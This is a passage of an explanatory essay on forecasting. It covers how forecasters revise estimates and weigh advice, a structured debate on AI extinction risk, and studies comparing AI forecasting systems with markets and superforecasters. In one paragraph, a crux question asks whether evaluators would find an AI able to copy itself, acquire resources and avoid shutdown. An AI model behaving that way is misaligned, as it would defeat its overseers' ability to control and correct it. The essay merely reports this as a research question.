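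When a forecaster who has left a forecast unchanged for months finally revises it, the revision reflects several months of news. A researcher who compares the revision with only the latest month's news may mistake it for over-reaction. Some of the over-reaction that Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues found in individual economists' forecasts could therefore come from delayed reporting. Baley and Turen found less over-reaction in their own data when they looked only at months with a revision and removed the influence of the average forecast.

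Concern for reputation may also push forecasters away from the average. In *Biased Surveys*, Gemmi and Valchev (2023) found that professional forecasters over-react to private information and under-react to public information, as one would expect if they wanted to stand out. They did not find this bias in forecasts made without such strategic incentives. The two papers differ on what forecasters want, but in both, a forecaster can fully understand public news and still report too small a response to it.

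Forecasters can sometimes help their reputation by repeating a forecast that is probably wrong. *Peer Feedback and Forecast Revision* (2025) models an expert who gives a first forecast and then sees contradictory evidence from a colleague. An evaluator will later learn the truth and judge the expert's ability. The expert considers how likely the first forecast is to be right, how much repeating it would help their reputation if it is, and how much revising it would help if it isn't. Suppose being right twice helps three times as much as correcting a mistake. The expert should repeat the first forecast if it has more than a 0.25 chance of being right, so an expert who now gives it a 0.3 chance will repeat it publicly.

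*Why Are Inflation Forecasts Sticky?* separates the burden of looking at new information from the burden of communicating a revision. Its tests on French and German inflation forecasts suggest that revisions depend partly on how much time has passed and partly on how far conditions have changed. Getting more honest updates would require knowing which burden matters, because easier access to data would reduce only the first. Anonymous forecasts might reduce the second, although readers could then no longer check who has been accurate.

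### When both sides have seen the same evidence

In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried to remove most of these obstacles through an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what would change their minds. In April and May 2023, they brought together 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 skeptics, nine of them superforecasters, to discuss whether AI would cause human extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilization by 2100. An earlier forecasting tournament had left a large disagreement on this question.

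Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, debated online and held video calls in which they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The skeptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Part of even this small convergence came from events outside the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because governments and the public were taking AI risk more seriously.

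Both groups could summarize each other's arguments well, so inattention and misunderstanding are unlikely to explain the remaining gap. Participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would mostly be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts for 2100. They and the researchers came up with about 250 ideas. The researchers turned 33 into questions for quick forecasts and chose four questions for longer study.

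One of the best questions was whether METR, an organization that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. Such a finding would worry the skeptics, who wanted real demonstrations more than theoretical arguments, while the lack of one by 2030 would reassure the concerned group. But Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants only from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points.

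The martingale property helps explain why. Suppose one person puts the risk at 25% and another at 1%, and both give the METR finding a 0.2 probability. The first would go to 41% if it happened and 21% if it didn't, and the second would go to 3% or 0.5%. The gap would be 38 points or 20.5 points, so the expected gap is 24 points, the same as now. As long as the first person stays above the second, no question can narrow their expected gap unless they assign different probabilities to its answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the project, similarly argues that if one question could settle a large disagreement, the two sides would probably already disagree less.

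Two people who interpret evidence identically can also move further apart in percentage points. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10 would raise a forecast of 0.12% to 1.2% and a forecast of 20% to 71%. Both people would have updated correctly, and the distance between them on the log-odds scale would not change. Evidence would need a likelihood ratio of about 200 to move a skeptic from 0.12% to 20%.

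Much of the disagreement seems to come from what the two groups believed before they looked at any particular evidence. The skeptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the observation that more intelligent species have often driven others to extinction. The median forecast in both groups was about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically relevant mental work by 2100. The groups were also much closer on a broader question about whether AI would cause extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being within a thousand years, with medians of 30% for the skeptics and 40% for the concerned group.

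This was a small study of people chosen because they disagreed, so it may exaggerate how persistent disagreements usually are. It also can't show which group is right. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts from the earlier tournament were about equally accurate on 38 questions resolved by mid-2025, so their records give little reason to prefer either side.

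Rosenberg and colleagues say that motivated reasoning may also have kept the groups apart, but their study did not test this. They found that one of the most informative questions for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think participants would more likely treat such a change as a sign of important new evidence than simply follow their peers.

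## Do people and AI systems make good use of other forecasts?

The two groups in the AI risk debate spent weeks explaining their reasons to each other. Forecasters more often see only a number, such as a colleague's estimate or a market price. The number reflects evidence, some of which they may never have seen, but doesn't show what that evidence was.

Psychologists measure how people respond to such a number with the *weight on advice*:

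weight on advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

Weight on advice measures how far people move from their first guess toward the advice, from 0 if they ignore it to 1 if they adopt it completely. In a sample question from *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), someone guesses that the Suez Canal opened in 1905 and then sees another person's guess of 1830. If they change their guess to 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years toward the advice, so their weight is 0.27. The canal opened in 1869, so 1885 is 16 years too late. A weight of 0.5 would have given 1867.5, which is only 1.5 years off.

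Correct updating always has an evidence sensitivity of 1, but the correct weight on advice depends on how accurate the adviser is and how much the adviser's information overlaps with the forecaster's.

### How much weight do people give to advice?

Yaniv asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, showed them another student's estimate of each date, and paid them for accurate final answers. They gave the advice an average weight of 0.27, although the advisers' errors were slightly smaller than their own. Yaniv calculated from the true dates that the best weight would have averaged 0.44. Students who knew more history sensibly gave advice less weight (0.20) than those who knew less (0.33).

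The weights varied widely around the average. The weight was about 0.3 or less in 58% of answers, about 0.7 or more in 22%, and close to an even compromise in only one in five.

Earlier experiments found similar discounting. In *Taking Advice* (Harvey and Fischer, 1997), people moved 20 to 30% of the way towards an adviser's estimate. Even experienced people took some advice from novices, and they took about twice as much on the most important judgments, perhaps to share responsibility for any mistake. *Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) found that people discounted both good and poor advice, and that advisers lost a good reputation more easily than they gained one.

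*A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2023) combined 129 data sets with 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39, meaning that people moved 39% of the way from their own estimate to the advice. The weight was 0.48 when people had reason to think the adviser was good and 0.32 when they had reason to think the adviser was poor. The true average may be lower, because the results showed signs of publication bias and studies usually record a move away from the advice as zero.

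People may also discount advice less when making forecasts than when answering factual questions. When they knew nothing distinctive about the adviser, they gave advice a weight of 0.35 on questions with a definite answer and 0.55 on uncertain or subjective ones. The second group includes both stock forecasts and matters of opinion, such as ratings of a service, so it's hard to say how much of the difference applies to forecasting.

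Yaniv proposed that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own estimate but not the adviser's. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*. They asked 99 people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them each of their answers beside someone else's and let them revise. For one country, the researchers presented an invented number as the person's own earlier answer and the real earlier answer as someone else's. If people were relying on their original reasons, the 76 who didn't notice the swap should have favoured the "advice", which was really their own answer. In this experiment and three others, people instead favoured whichever number they believed was their own.

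The weight people give an estimate also depends on whether they have made their own and on what the estimate is called. In *Judgmental aggregation strategies depend on whether the self is involved*, participants averaged two estimates when both came from other people, but often ignored advice when revising their own estimate. Milyavsky and Gvili found in six experiments that people gave an estimate more weight when the researchers called it advice rather than an opinion.

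### Why would averaging usually do better?

Suppose two people are equally accurate and their errors are independent. If each person's squared error averages 1, putting a weight of *w* on the other's estimate reduces that average to (1 − w)² + w². The lowest possible value is 0.50, at a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0.27 gives 0.61, so a person who discounts the other's estimate this much still gets nearly four fifths of the benefit of weighting the two equally.

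Yaniv's results fit this calculation, since seeing a second estimate mattered much more than giving it exactly the right weight. After seeing the advice, students reduced their average error from 56 years to 45, or by about 20%. Adding 0.17 to every weight, to bring the average up to 0.44, would have reduced the remaining error by only 3 to 6%.

When people discount advice, they miss a larger gain in accuracy if they have several advisers. According to Yaniv (2012), people give other opinions about the same total weight whether they see two, four or eight of them. With eight independent advisers who are each as accurate as the person they advise, the correct total weight is 8/9, which reduces the average squared error from 1 to 0.11. A total weight of 0.3 reduces it only to 0.50.

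Advice can also be worthless. In another of Yaniv's experiments, a computer produced the "advice" by moving each person's own estimate up or down by a fixed number of years, and the result was as likely to point away from the truth as towards it. People couldn't tell that the advisers did not exist, and they gave the advice average weights between 0.23 and 0.38. Their accuracy hardly improved. They gave slightly more weight to advice that pointed in the right direction, so they were using some knowledge of their own.

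### When is it reasonable to discount another forecast?

In the port example, how a forecaster should respond to a colleague's forecast depends on what the colleague has read. The forecaster has seen one report about the union halls and puts the chance of a strike at 0.46. The colleague, who started from the same prior of 0.30, puts it at 0.63. The table gives the correct response in three situations, assuming that every genuine report has a likelihood ratio of 2.

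| What the colleague has read | Correct new forecast | Weight on advice |
|---|---|---|
| The same report and a copy of it, which the colleague took for a second report | 0.46 | 0 |
| The same report and one independent report | 0.63 | 1 |
| Two reports, both independent of the first | 0.77 | 1.8 |

The colleague's forecast is 0.63 in all three cases, but the correct response ranges from ignoring it to forecasting well above it. Averaging would give 0.55, which is wrong each time. Averaging works best when two estimates differ because of random errors. When they differ because each person has separate evidence, the combined forecast should often be more extreme than either.

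*Did You See What I Saw?* (Kwasnica, Velthuis and Williams, 2019) describes an experiment on forecasting a company's earnings. Participants chose one of two information sources, made a forecast, saw the forecast of another participant picked at random, and then revised their own. They didn't know which source the other person had used, and if it was the same as theirs, the other forecast added little.

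People still under-reacted to the other forecast. Much of this came from underestimating how closely other people's actions reflect their information. Less sophisticated participants over-reacted when they learned only that the other person had seen good news, but under-reacted when they also saw that person's forecast, even though the forecast added no information in this experiment.

Trouche and colleagues suggest that people also have reason to be cautious because others may gain by misleading them. This makes discounting advice sensible in general, but it doesn't justify much discounting in experiments where the advisers are anonymous students with nothing to gain.

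### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

In 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament tested whether 169 superforecasters and experts could persuade each other to change their forecasts of risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. After months of paid discussion, their views had barely converged. The disagreement about AI led to the smaller debate described earlier.

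The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that, on the tournament's 38 resolved questions, the median of all participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual. Most participants could therefore have improved on these questions by moving towards the group median. Individually, they did no better than a rule that always predicted no change.

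Each group could also have improved some of its forecasts by learning from the other. Superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that AI systems later made on four benchmarks, while experts gave it 24.6%. The superforecasters did better on climate technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the experts expected $3.50. The actual cost was $7.50. Averaging the two forecasts could not have corrected the error because both were too low, and the average of $4.00 is less accurate than the superforecasters' own forecast.

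Participants' accuracy on these questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the long-term risks, so it doesn't show who should have changed their estimates of extinction risk.

### What happens when an AI forecaster sees the market price?

Language models can read forecasts by people or other models, but the most extensive evidence concerns market prices. ForecastBench, a benchmark by Karger and colleagues, takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites and records each question's price ten days before forecasts are due. It then runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the price in their input, to measure how much the price helps.

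In *The Copier Line*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, an author using the name Dominus (2026) examined 2,916 of these pairs. The scores are on the benchmark's Brier Index, which is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), after an adjustment for question difficulty. Higher scores are better, and someone who always says 0.5 gets 50. The last column of the table converts the index back to a Brier score.

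| Forecast on market questions | Brier Index | Equivalent Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline models without the price (median) | 51.5 | 0.235 |
| Baseline models with the price (median) | 68.1 | 0.102 |
| The price the models saw, unchanged | 70.9 | 0.085 |
| The price on the day forecasts were due | 72.3 | 0.077 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 75.6 | 0.060 |

Seeing the price greatly improved the models' forecasts, but they would have done better by repeating it. Their Brier score was 0.017 worse than the price's, which is the gap one would expect if they had repeated the price with random errors of about 13 percentage points.

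Other analyses of the benchmark also found that the price helps, but by much less. In Karger and colleagues' results from 2024, the price improved the Brier score of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet on market questions from 0.133 to 0.107. Vaticinus Research (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price*, compared 46 pairs of runs from July 2024. All 17 models improved when they had the price, typically by 0.033. The index scores that Dominus reports imply a gain of 0.13. The analyses cover different models and questions, which may explain the difference, but the larger figure is not a reliable estimate of how much a price usually helps.

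### Do most AI forecasters do worse than the market?

Dominus also tested 527 ForecastBench entries against the market. After a correction for multiple tests, 442 did significantly worse and none did significantly better. The test used the market price on the day forecasts were due, which was ten days newer than the price the entries were given, though the post says the 442 did worse than the older price. On 3,175 questions, the newer price had a Brier score of 0.077 and the older one 0.084. A forecaster who copied the older price exactly would therefore score worse than the newer one on average, and with enough questions the difference would be significant.

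So the figure of 442 doesn't show that this many forecasters misused the price. A fairer comparison is with 70.9, the score they would have received by repeating the older price. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 did no better than that. This count doesn't allow for luck, and outside teams don't publish what their systems read, so some of those systems may never have seen the price.

Two entries, the superforecasters' median forecast and a system from the company Cassi AI, came close to showing that they could beat even the newer price. Cassi's system searches for recent information and combines several models. Both entries beat the market in tests without the correction, with p-values of 0.017 and 0.004. Dominus considers these tests fair because other people had already singled out both entries. But the Forecasting Research Institute had singled out Cassi's system because it ranked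 high, so its good score on much the same questions isn't independent evidence.

### Is it wrong to copy the price?

*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, 2025) reports that some models copied the market price. Forecasts from OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was given, and 26 of the 122 matched exactly. On market questions, it outperformed the other models, including several newer ones.

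Copying the market's forecast was probably the best option for a model without search tools. Its training text ended months earlier, while traders had read the latest news, so it rarely had a good reason to disagree with them. Bastani and colleagues object to copying because it reveals little about a model's own ability. That is a problem for a benchmark, but not for someone who just wants an accurate forecast.

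But a forecast close to the price may not have been copied. About half of the market questions have prices within 0.05 of 0 or 1, where most sensible forecasters would agree. A system with search tools might also have found a newer price, or worked through the evidence and reached the same answer. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed about right, a judgment that looks the same as copying if you see only the forecast.

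A better test is whether a forecast adds information that the market price lacks. Vaticinus Research, which develops forecasting systems, built a statistical model that predicts outcomes from the price alone, then measured how much its log loss fell when it also used an AI model's forecast. Across 25 rounds from 2024 to 2026, the reduction averaged only about 0.001 per forecast, and newer AI models did no better than older ones. Using an individual superforecaster's forecasts instead reduced log loss by about 0.09.

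The human figure comes from a single round with 56 market questions. The superforecasters worked during the ten days after the benchmark recorded its prices and could look up what had happened since. If Vaticinus Research used those older prices, as its description suggests, some of the human advantage came from newer information. Newer information probably doesn't explain the whole advantage, because Dominus found that the superforecasters' median had a Brier score of 0.083 on the resolved questions, compared with 0.100 for the newer price.

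Systems that do their own research may add more than the baseline models. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes an AI system that was slightly less accurate than the market on 1,610 questions, but combining its forecasts with the market's gave better results than the market alone.

A less accurate forecast can improve a more accurate one if the two make different errors. Suppose the market typically misses the true probability by 0.10 and an AI forecaster misses it by 0.12. If their errors are independent, the average of the two typically misses by only 0.08. An AI forecaster that just repeats the market price with some random error added could also miss by 0.12, but averaging it with the price would not help. The two AI forecasters would look the same on a leaderboard of Brier scores, although only the first is useful to someone who can already see the price.

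Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) describes a *Financial Times* test in which an AI system matched but did not beat the market in forecasting the Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions. According to the system's explanation of one forecast, it had relied heavily on market prices. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, contrasts this with September 2025, when its forecasters put the chance of a rate cut at 100% while the market stayed in the low 90s. The Fed did cut rates, but the forecasters' Brier score on that question was better than the market's by less than 0.01. Because the Fed has only eight scheduled decisions a year, showing that anyone reliably improves on the market's forecasts would take a long time.

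## Do AI forecasters predict better when given more information?

The best AI systems now forecast about as accurately as the best people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute could not show that the top systems on ForecastBench were less accurate than the superforecasters' median. The p-values were 0.41 for Cassi AI's system, about 0.15 for two from xAI and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. This doesn't prove that the systems are as accurate as the superforecasters, and the human forecasts date from 2024, but another contest gave a similar result.

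The forecasting site Metaculus runs tournaments in which a team of ten professional forecasters competes with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won the summer round by 0.26 points per question, a margin that could easily be luck (p = 0.935). They had won by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Most bots are still much weaker than the best ones, and a team of all 274 lost to the professionals by 12 points. Four of the ten professionals each beat every bot.

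De Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that AI agents held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup in August 2026. Good Judgment disputes that AI now matches superforecasters. It says that language models have not done so in its work for clients, though it admits that this is a small sample. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) accepts that AI matches superforecasters on ordinary questions but asks whether it also does so on others, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

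Leading systems look up current information before they forecast. Cassi's system breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news on them and filters out old or irrelevant results. It also combines several models, so its rank doesn't show how much the information helped. To measure that, researchers have to run the same model with and without the information.

### What happened when models received extra facts?

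Schneider and Schramm tested this with 202 yes-or-no questions from a Metaculus tournament in the second quarter of 2025. They used OpenAI's GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose training data ended before the questions appeared. Gemini condensed forecasters' public comments on each question into three separate pieces of information. The models then forecast with none, one or all three of these pieces.

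One question was whether new US claims for unemployment benefits would exceed 220,000 in a particular week of June. The first piece of information was that claims had reached 247,000 three weeks earlier and 239,000 the week before that. The second listed other signs of a weakening job market, and the third named states where claims had risen or fallen and companies that had announced layoffs. Someone who had read the first piece would probably learn little from the other two.

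Schneider and Schramm made the comparison twice. In one version, all three models answered every question. In the other, three copies of one model answered each question, and the researchers rotated the models between questions. The table shows how the information changed log loss, with 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published standard errors. Negative numbers are improvements.

| | One piece of information | All three pieces |
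|---|---|---|
| Three different models | −0.025 (−0.094 to 0.044) | −0.038 (−0.114 to 0.038) |
| Three copies of one model | 0.001 (−0.075 to 0.077) | −0.008 (−0.084 to 0.068) |

None of these changes is statistically significant, but the intervals are wide. For three different models with all the information, the estimated change in log loss is −0.038, with a 95% interval from −0.114 to 0.038. The log loss without extra information was 0.567, so the interval runs from a 20% improvement to a 7% deterioration.

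In the port example, a perfect response to the union hall report would improve the expected log loss by 0.071, and both intervals in the last column include that gain. If the extra facts were as strong as that report, models could have produced these results by either using the facts perfectly or ignoring them.

The two rows also measure nearly the same thing, because the same three models were answering the same questions and none had yet seen another's forecast. Much of the difference between −0.038 and −0.008 may therefore be chance.

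In the next stage, each model read the other two forecasts and the reasons for them, and could then revise its own. In groups of different models with the same information, this improved the log loss of the group's median forecast by 0.020, or about 4% (p = 0.017). When the different models each had a different piece of information, the improvement was 0.022 but not significant (p = 0.18). Groups of identical models got slightly worse, though not significantly. The only significant result would not remain significant after a standard correction for running four tests.

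Schneider and Schramm tested discussion and information differently, which explains why a gain of 0.020 from discussion was significant when a gain of 0.038 from information was not. To test discussion, they compared each group's forecast with its earlier forecast on the same question, which removed most of the luck in the outcomes and gave a standard error of only 0.008. To test information, they used a regression that predicted log loss from the amount of information alone. Matching those forecasts question by question would probably have given a much clearer answer.

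The scores can't show whether the extra facts changed the forecasts. Schneider and Schramm read the models' explanations and found that models with more information often cited outside facts that seemed relevant. These models had processed the material, but they could have cited a fact without changing the probability. The instructions may also have made the models respond less to the facts, because they told every model that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. Schneider and Schramm suggest two other explanations. The summaries may have lost important details, or the extra facts may have made the models overconfident.

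### Studies in which search helped

Other studies have found clear gains from letting models search for information. *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 230 events from the prediction market Polymarket. Each model forecast every event on several past dates. In one version, it had only the question. In another, it could also run calculations and search an archive of 18.8 million news articles, reading only those published by the forecast date.

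Most of the questions had more than two possible answers, so the Brier score adds up the squared errors for all of them and can be as high as 2. Giving every answer an equal chance scored 0.771, and the market scored 0.498. The research tools improved every model's score, lowering the average from about 0.76 to 0.63. GPT-5.5 improved from 0.698 to 0.564, and the answer it rated most likely was correct on 58% of questions, up from 44%.

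These gains may not come entirely from information, because the models with tools could also run code and work in several steps. The change over time is better evidence that information helped. Models with tools improved from an average of 0.670 over the first third of an event to 0.606 over the last third, while models without tools stayed near 0.769. The tools were the same throughout and only the archive grew, so the new articles probably caused the improvement.

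Ye and colleagues chose questions and dates for which information was likely to help. They kept only questions for which the archive held enough evidence to support an informed forecast, and favoured dates with a lot of news and large movements in the market price. Their results show that models can use good evidence when it exists, but not how often it exists for a typical question.

Tests on past events can also exaggerate the value of search when the results include pages written after the outcome. Tao and colleagues repeated searches on 60 questions after the answers were known, with the search services set to return only earlier pages. One service's results still nearly gave away the outcome for 92% of the questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash had a Brier score of 0.080 with those results and 0.224 with results saved before the outcome.

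Ye and colleagues' archive should be safer than a live search because it contains stored copies of news articles. They relied partly on the dates listed on the pages, so some later information could have slipped in. But all 12 models did worse than the market, which would be surprising if the articles often contained the answer.

*LLM-SoccerArena* avoids this problem because it collected forecasts before kick-off. Seven models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup, with and without web search. For forecasts made a day before each match, web search improved the average Brier score for the three possible results from 0.535 to 0.512. The 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.004 to 0.040.

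Though small, this gain seems to have been a large part of what was possible. Bookmakers' odds just before kick-off scored 0.498, only 0.037 better than the models without search, and web access closed about three fifths of that gap. The models may have partly copied the bookmakers. With web access, the models' explanations mentioned betting markets or odds 60 percentage points more often, and injuries or line-ups 53 points more often.

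The models searched in 84.5% of the forecasts that allowed it, and the rate for individual models ranged from 48% to 100%. If forecasts without a search gained nothing, the average improvement in those with one would be about 0.027, compared with 0.023 across all forecasts that allowed search. Comparing only the forecasts that used search would be less reliable, because models may search more often for some matches than for others.

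The largest differences in accuracy appear when researchers separate questions by what the retrieved text contains. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) examines a small model trained for forecasting, which read news articles and then answered open-ended questions with a name or short phrase. The model was right 86 to 94% of the time when the articles mentioned the correct answer, and 26 to 33% of the time when they didn't.

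The articles did not necessarily report the outcome. For example, they might have named the eventual winner as one of several candidates, and the model then usually picked the right one. Some of the difference may also arise because widely expected outcomes are easier to predict and more likely to appear in the news.

Articles containing the answer seem to have been uncommon. The model answered about 37% of the main test questions correctly. If it scores about 90% when the answer is in the text and 30% when it isn't, then roughly one question in eight had the answer in the text. Even a very large benefit on those questions would then raise the overall average only modestly.

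Most individual articles also made little difference. Sarfati and colleagues removed one article at a time, 1,303 times in all, and the model's stated confidence changed by 0.05 or less in 65% of cases. Some of the larger changes were probably due to chance, since the model's answers vary even when the input stays the same.

### Do models miss the evidence or misread it?

When a model runs its own searches, a poor forecast may come from a poor search or from poor reasoning about good results. Tao and colleagues could separate the two because all their models read the same saved search results. Without any results, the four models in their main comparison had Brier scores between 0.258 and 0.300, all worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always forecasting 0.5. With the results, they scored between 0.217 and 0.244, still worse than the market's 0.176.

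They then looked for the cause of the remaining gap. All of it came from the 19% of forecasting occasions on which the models did much worse than the market. For each of these, Gemini 3.8 Flash was given the outcome, looked for a fact that would have improved the forecast, and checked whether the models had seen it. Public information that the models had not seen accounted for nearly three times as much of the gap as information they had seen but misread.

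Usually another search service had found the missing fact, or the model that planned the searches had never looked for it. Some facts were in sales trackers and data dashboards that ordinary search does not cover. These labels are somewhat uncertain, because a judge who knows the outcome can easily call a fact decisive when it would have looked unremarkable at the time. The three-to-one ratio covers only cases in which the models did much worse than the market, so it doesn't show that models generally interpret evidence well.

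Tao and colleagues also used Gemini to classify each set of search results by the outcome it supported. The table gives the range of Brier scores for the four models.

| What the search results supported | Models | Market |
|---|---|---|
| The correct outcome | 0.120 to 0.140 | 0.137 |
| Mixed | 0.266 to 0.301 | 0.222 |
| The wrong outcome | 0.387 to 0.449 | 0.313 |

When the results pointed to the correct outcome, the models did about as well as the market. They did worse than the market when the results were mixed or misleading, perhaps because traders had seen other information or were better at recognising weak evidence. The scores alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations.

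The choice of search service mattered at least as much as the choice of model. Gemini's Brier score ranged from 0.212 to 0.255 across four search services, a difference of 0.043. The four models differed by only 0.027 when they all used results from the same service. Most of Gemini's range came from Serper, which returns Google's ranked results and had the smallest share of relevant pages. Gemini scored similarly with the other three services, although they mostly returned different pages.

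Metaculus found no such effect in its spring 2026 tournament. Eleven of its bots used the same model, DeepSeek-R1, with different search set-ups, and their scores were close enough that chance could explain the differences. The two findings are compatible if most search tools find enough of the useful pages and a few do not. DeepSeek-R1 is also an older model and may have made less use of what the better searches found.

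### Why do the results differ?

Much of the disagreement between these studies makes sense if models benefit from new, decisive facts but not from additional text. In Tao and colleagues' data, more than 40% of the web addresses in each search were new, but the number of new addresses had almost no correlation with how far the models moved their forecasts (0.02). Changes in the forecasts were more closely correlated with changes in the market price (0.26), which presumably moved when something important happened.

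Ye and colleagues found a similar pattern in accuracy, which improved more when more new evidence had appeared. They used the notes that other models kept to estimate how much new evidence had appeared between two forecast dates. Between those dates, the Brier score improved by 0.007 in the quarter of cases with the least new evidence and by 0.071 in the quarter with the most. Models that recorded more of the new evidence also tended to improve more over an event (correlation 0.74). Improvement correlated less strongly with the number of searches (0.31) and the number of articles opened (0.49), although with only 12 models all three correlations are uncertain.

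The value of information also depends on what the forecaster could work out without it. Schneider and Schramm's models already beat a constant forecast of 0.5 using only the question and its background, with a log loss of about 0.57 compared with 0.69. Tao and colleagues excluded questions that were nearly settled according to the market. On the rest, their models did no better than a constant 0.5 until they were given search results, so information had more room to help. Xu, Tang and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* that text is most useful when past numbers don't already contain the signal. For example, news of a new policy can appear before the policy has affected any statistics.

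Search also lets a model look for information it wasn't given. A model that reads that claims were 247,000 three weeks ago can look for last week's figure. Schneider and Schramm's models had only summaries of what forecasters had chosen to discuss. But searching well takes some skill, and retrieval has made some small models' forecasts worse.

Only one of the three studies that tested whether information becomes more useful as an event approaches found that it did. In that study, by Ye and colleagues, the models improved steadily. In *LLM-SoccerArena*, forecasts with web access improved by only 0.0054 between the opening of a tournament stage and the day before a match, and by another 0.0021 in the last 22 hours. In Tao and colleagues' study, scores stayed roughly flat as the event approached.

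The studies asked about different kinds of event, which probably explains much of this difference. A bill may pass committee and floor votes weeks before the deadline, so a forecaster who keeps reading can learn most of the answer early. Most of what decides a football match happens after kick-off, and a confirmed line-up adds little to what the odds already reflect. Tao and colleagues drew about three quarters of their questions from sports and culture, and stopped collecting evidence before each event began. All their questions closed within two weeks, while many of Ye and colleagues' events lasted longer, leaving more time for the news to change.

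When a decisive fact does appear before the deadline, models can respond quickly. One of Tao and colleagues' questions was whether a new release's Metascore, an average of critics' ratings, would be above 90. Scores above 90 appeared online the day after the release. All the models raised their forecasts sharply the next time they received search results, while the market price was still below 0.5. The final score was above 90.

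## When do AI forecasters ignore evidence, and when do they overweight it?

The early Metascores were decisive evidence, but most news is less clear. Researchers disagree about how much models generally change their forecasts in response to news. Some report that models barely respond, and others that a few headlines can overturn a sound forecast. Part of the disagreement comes from how they measured the changes, but both failures occur.

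### EvolveCast and the case for under-reaction

In *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, Yuan, Ding and Vlachos introduced EvolveCast, a test that compares how models revise their forecasts with how the crowd on Metaculus revises its own. They used yes-or-no questions with at least 100 forecasts each. They treated each comment on a question as a sign of news, searched for articles from the week before, and kept the headline of the article most similar to the comment. This gave them 1,613 pairs of a question and a news item.

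Yuan and colleagues tested six models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Each model rated the likelihood of every event from 1 to 10 in two separate runs. In the first run, it had only the question and the date the question opened. In the second, it had the headline and the date of the news. The researchers then labelled the model's revision and the crowd's as up, down or unchanged.

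The labels agreed in 22 to 35% of cases. Picking one of the three labels at random would produce agreement a third of the time, so no model did much better than guessing and most did worse. When three of the models were asked only whether the news should move the forecast up, down or not at all, agreement rose to 49% for the best of them. Giving that model every headline so far, instead of just the latest, lowered its agreement to 44%. With the longer list, the larger models answered "up" more often when the crowd hadn't moved. Showing the models the crowd's own forecast did not measurably help either.

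Yuan and colleagues' data don't establish their conclusion that models respond far too little to new evidence. *Hearsay or Fact?* notes that they never directly compared the size of the models' revisions with the size of the crowd's. They report the average squared difference between the two, 0.023 to 0.027. A model could get that score by revising its forecasts too little, too much or in the wrong direction. Telling these apart would require at least the score of a forecaster who never revises.

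The rating scale also makes models look unresponsive. EvolveCast counts any change in the crowd's forecast as movement, so a shift from 0.60 to 0.63 is "up". A model that agrees completely with the crowd will answer 6 out of 10 both times, which EvolveCast counts as "still".

The crowd's revision is also an imperfect standard because it reflects everything forecasters learned since the question opened. The model saw only one headline, so it should often have moved less. Yuan and colleagues also converted the crowd's probabilities with a formula that turns certainty into 0.73. A rise from 0.60 to 0.80 becomes one from 0.57 to 0.66, so a model that matched the crowd's actual revision would appear to overreact.

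Small models judge the direction of news somewhat better than chance when asked only for the direction, but they lose most of this advantage when they have to express it as a change between two ratings. The test can't show whether larger models under-react.

### Do models reinforce their first answer?

He and colleagues looked for a different fault, a breach of the martingale property. Their *Martingale Score* is the slope of a regression that tries to predict a forecaster's revision from the forecast they started with:

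revision = constant + score × prior

A positive score means that high forecasts tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which He and colleagues call *belief entrenchment*. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025 on forecasting questions, on debates from an online forum where people invite others to change their minds, and on decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. Another model, GPT-4o, read the reasoning and estimated the probability it expressed at each stage.

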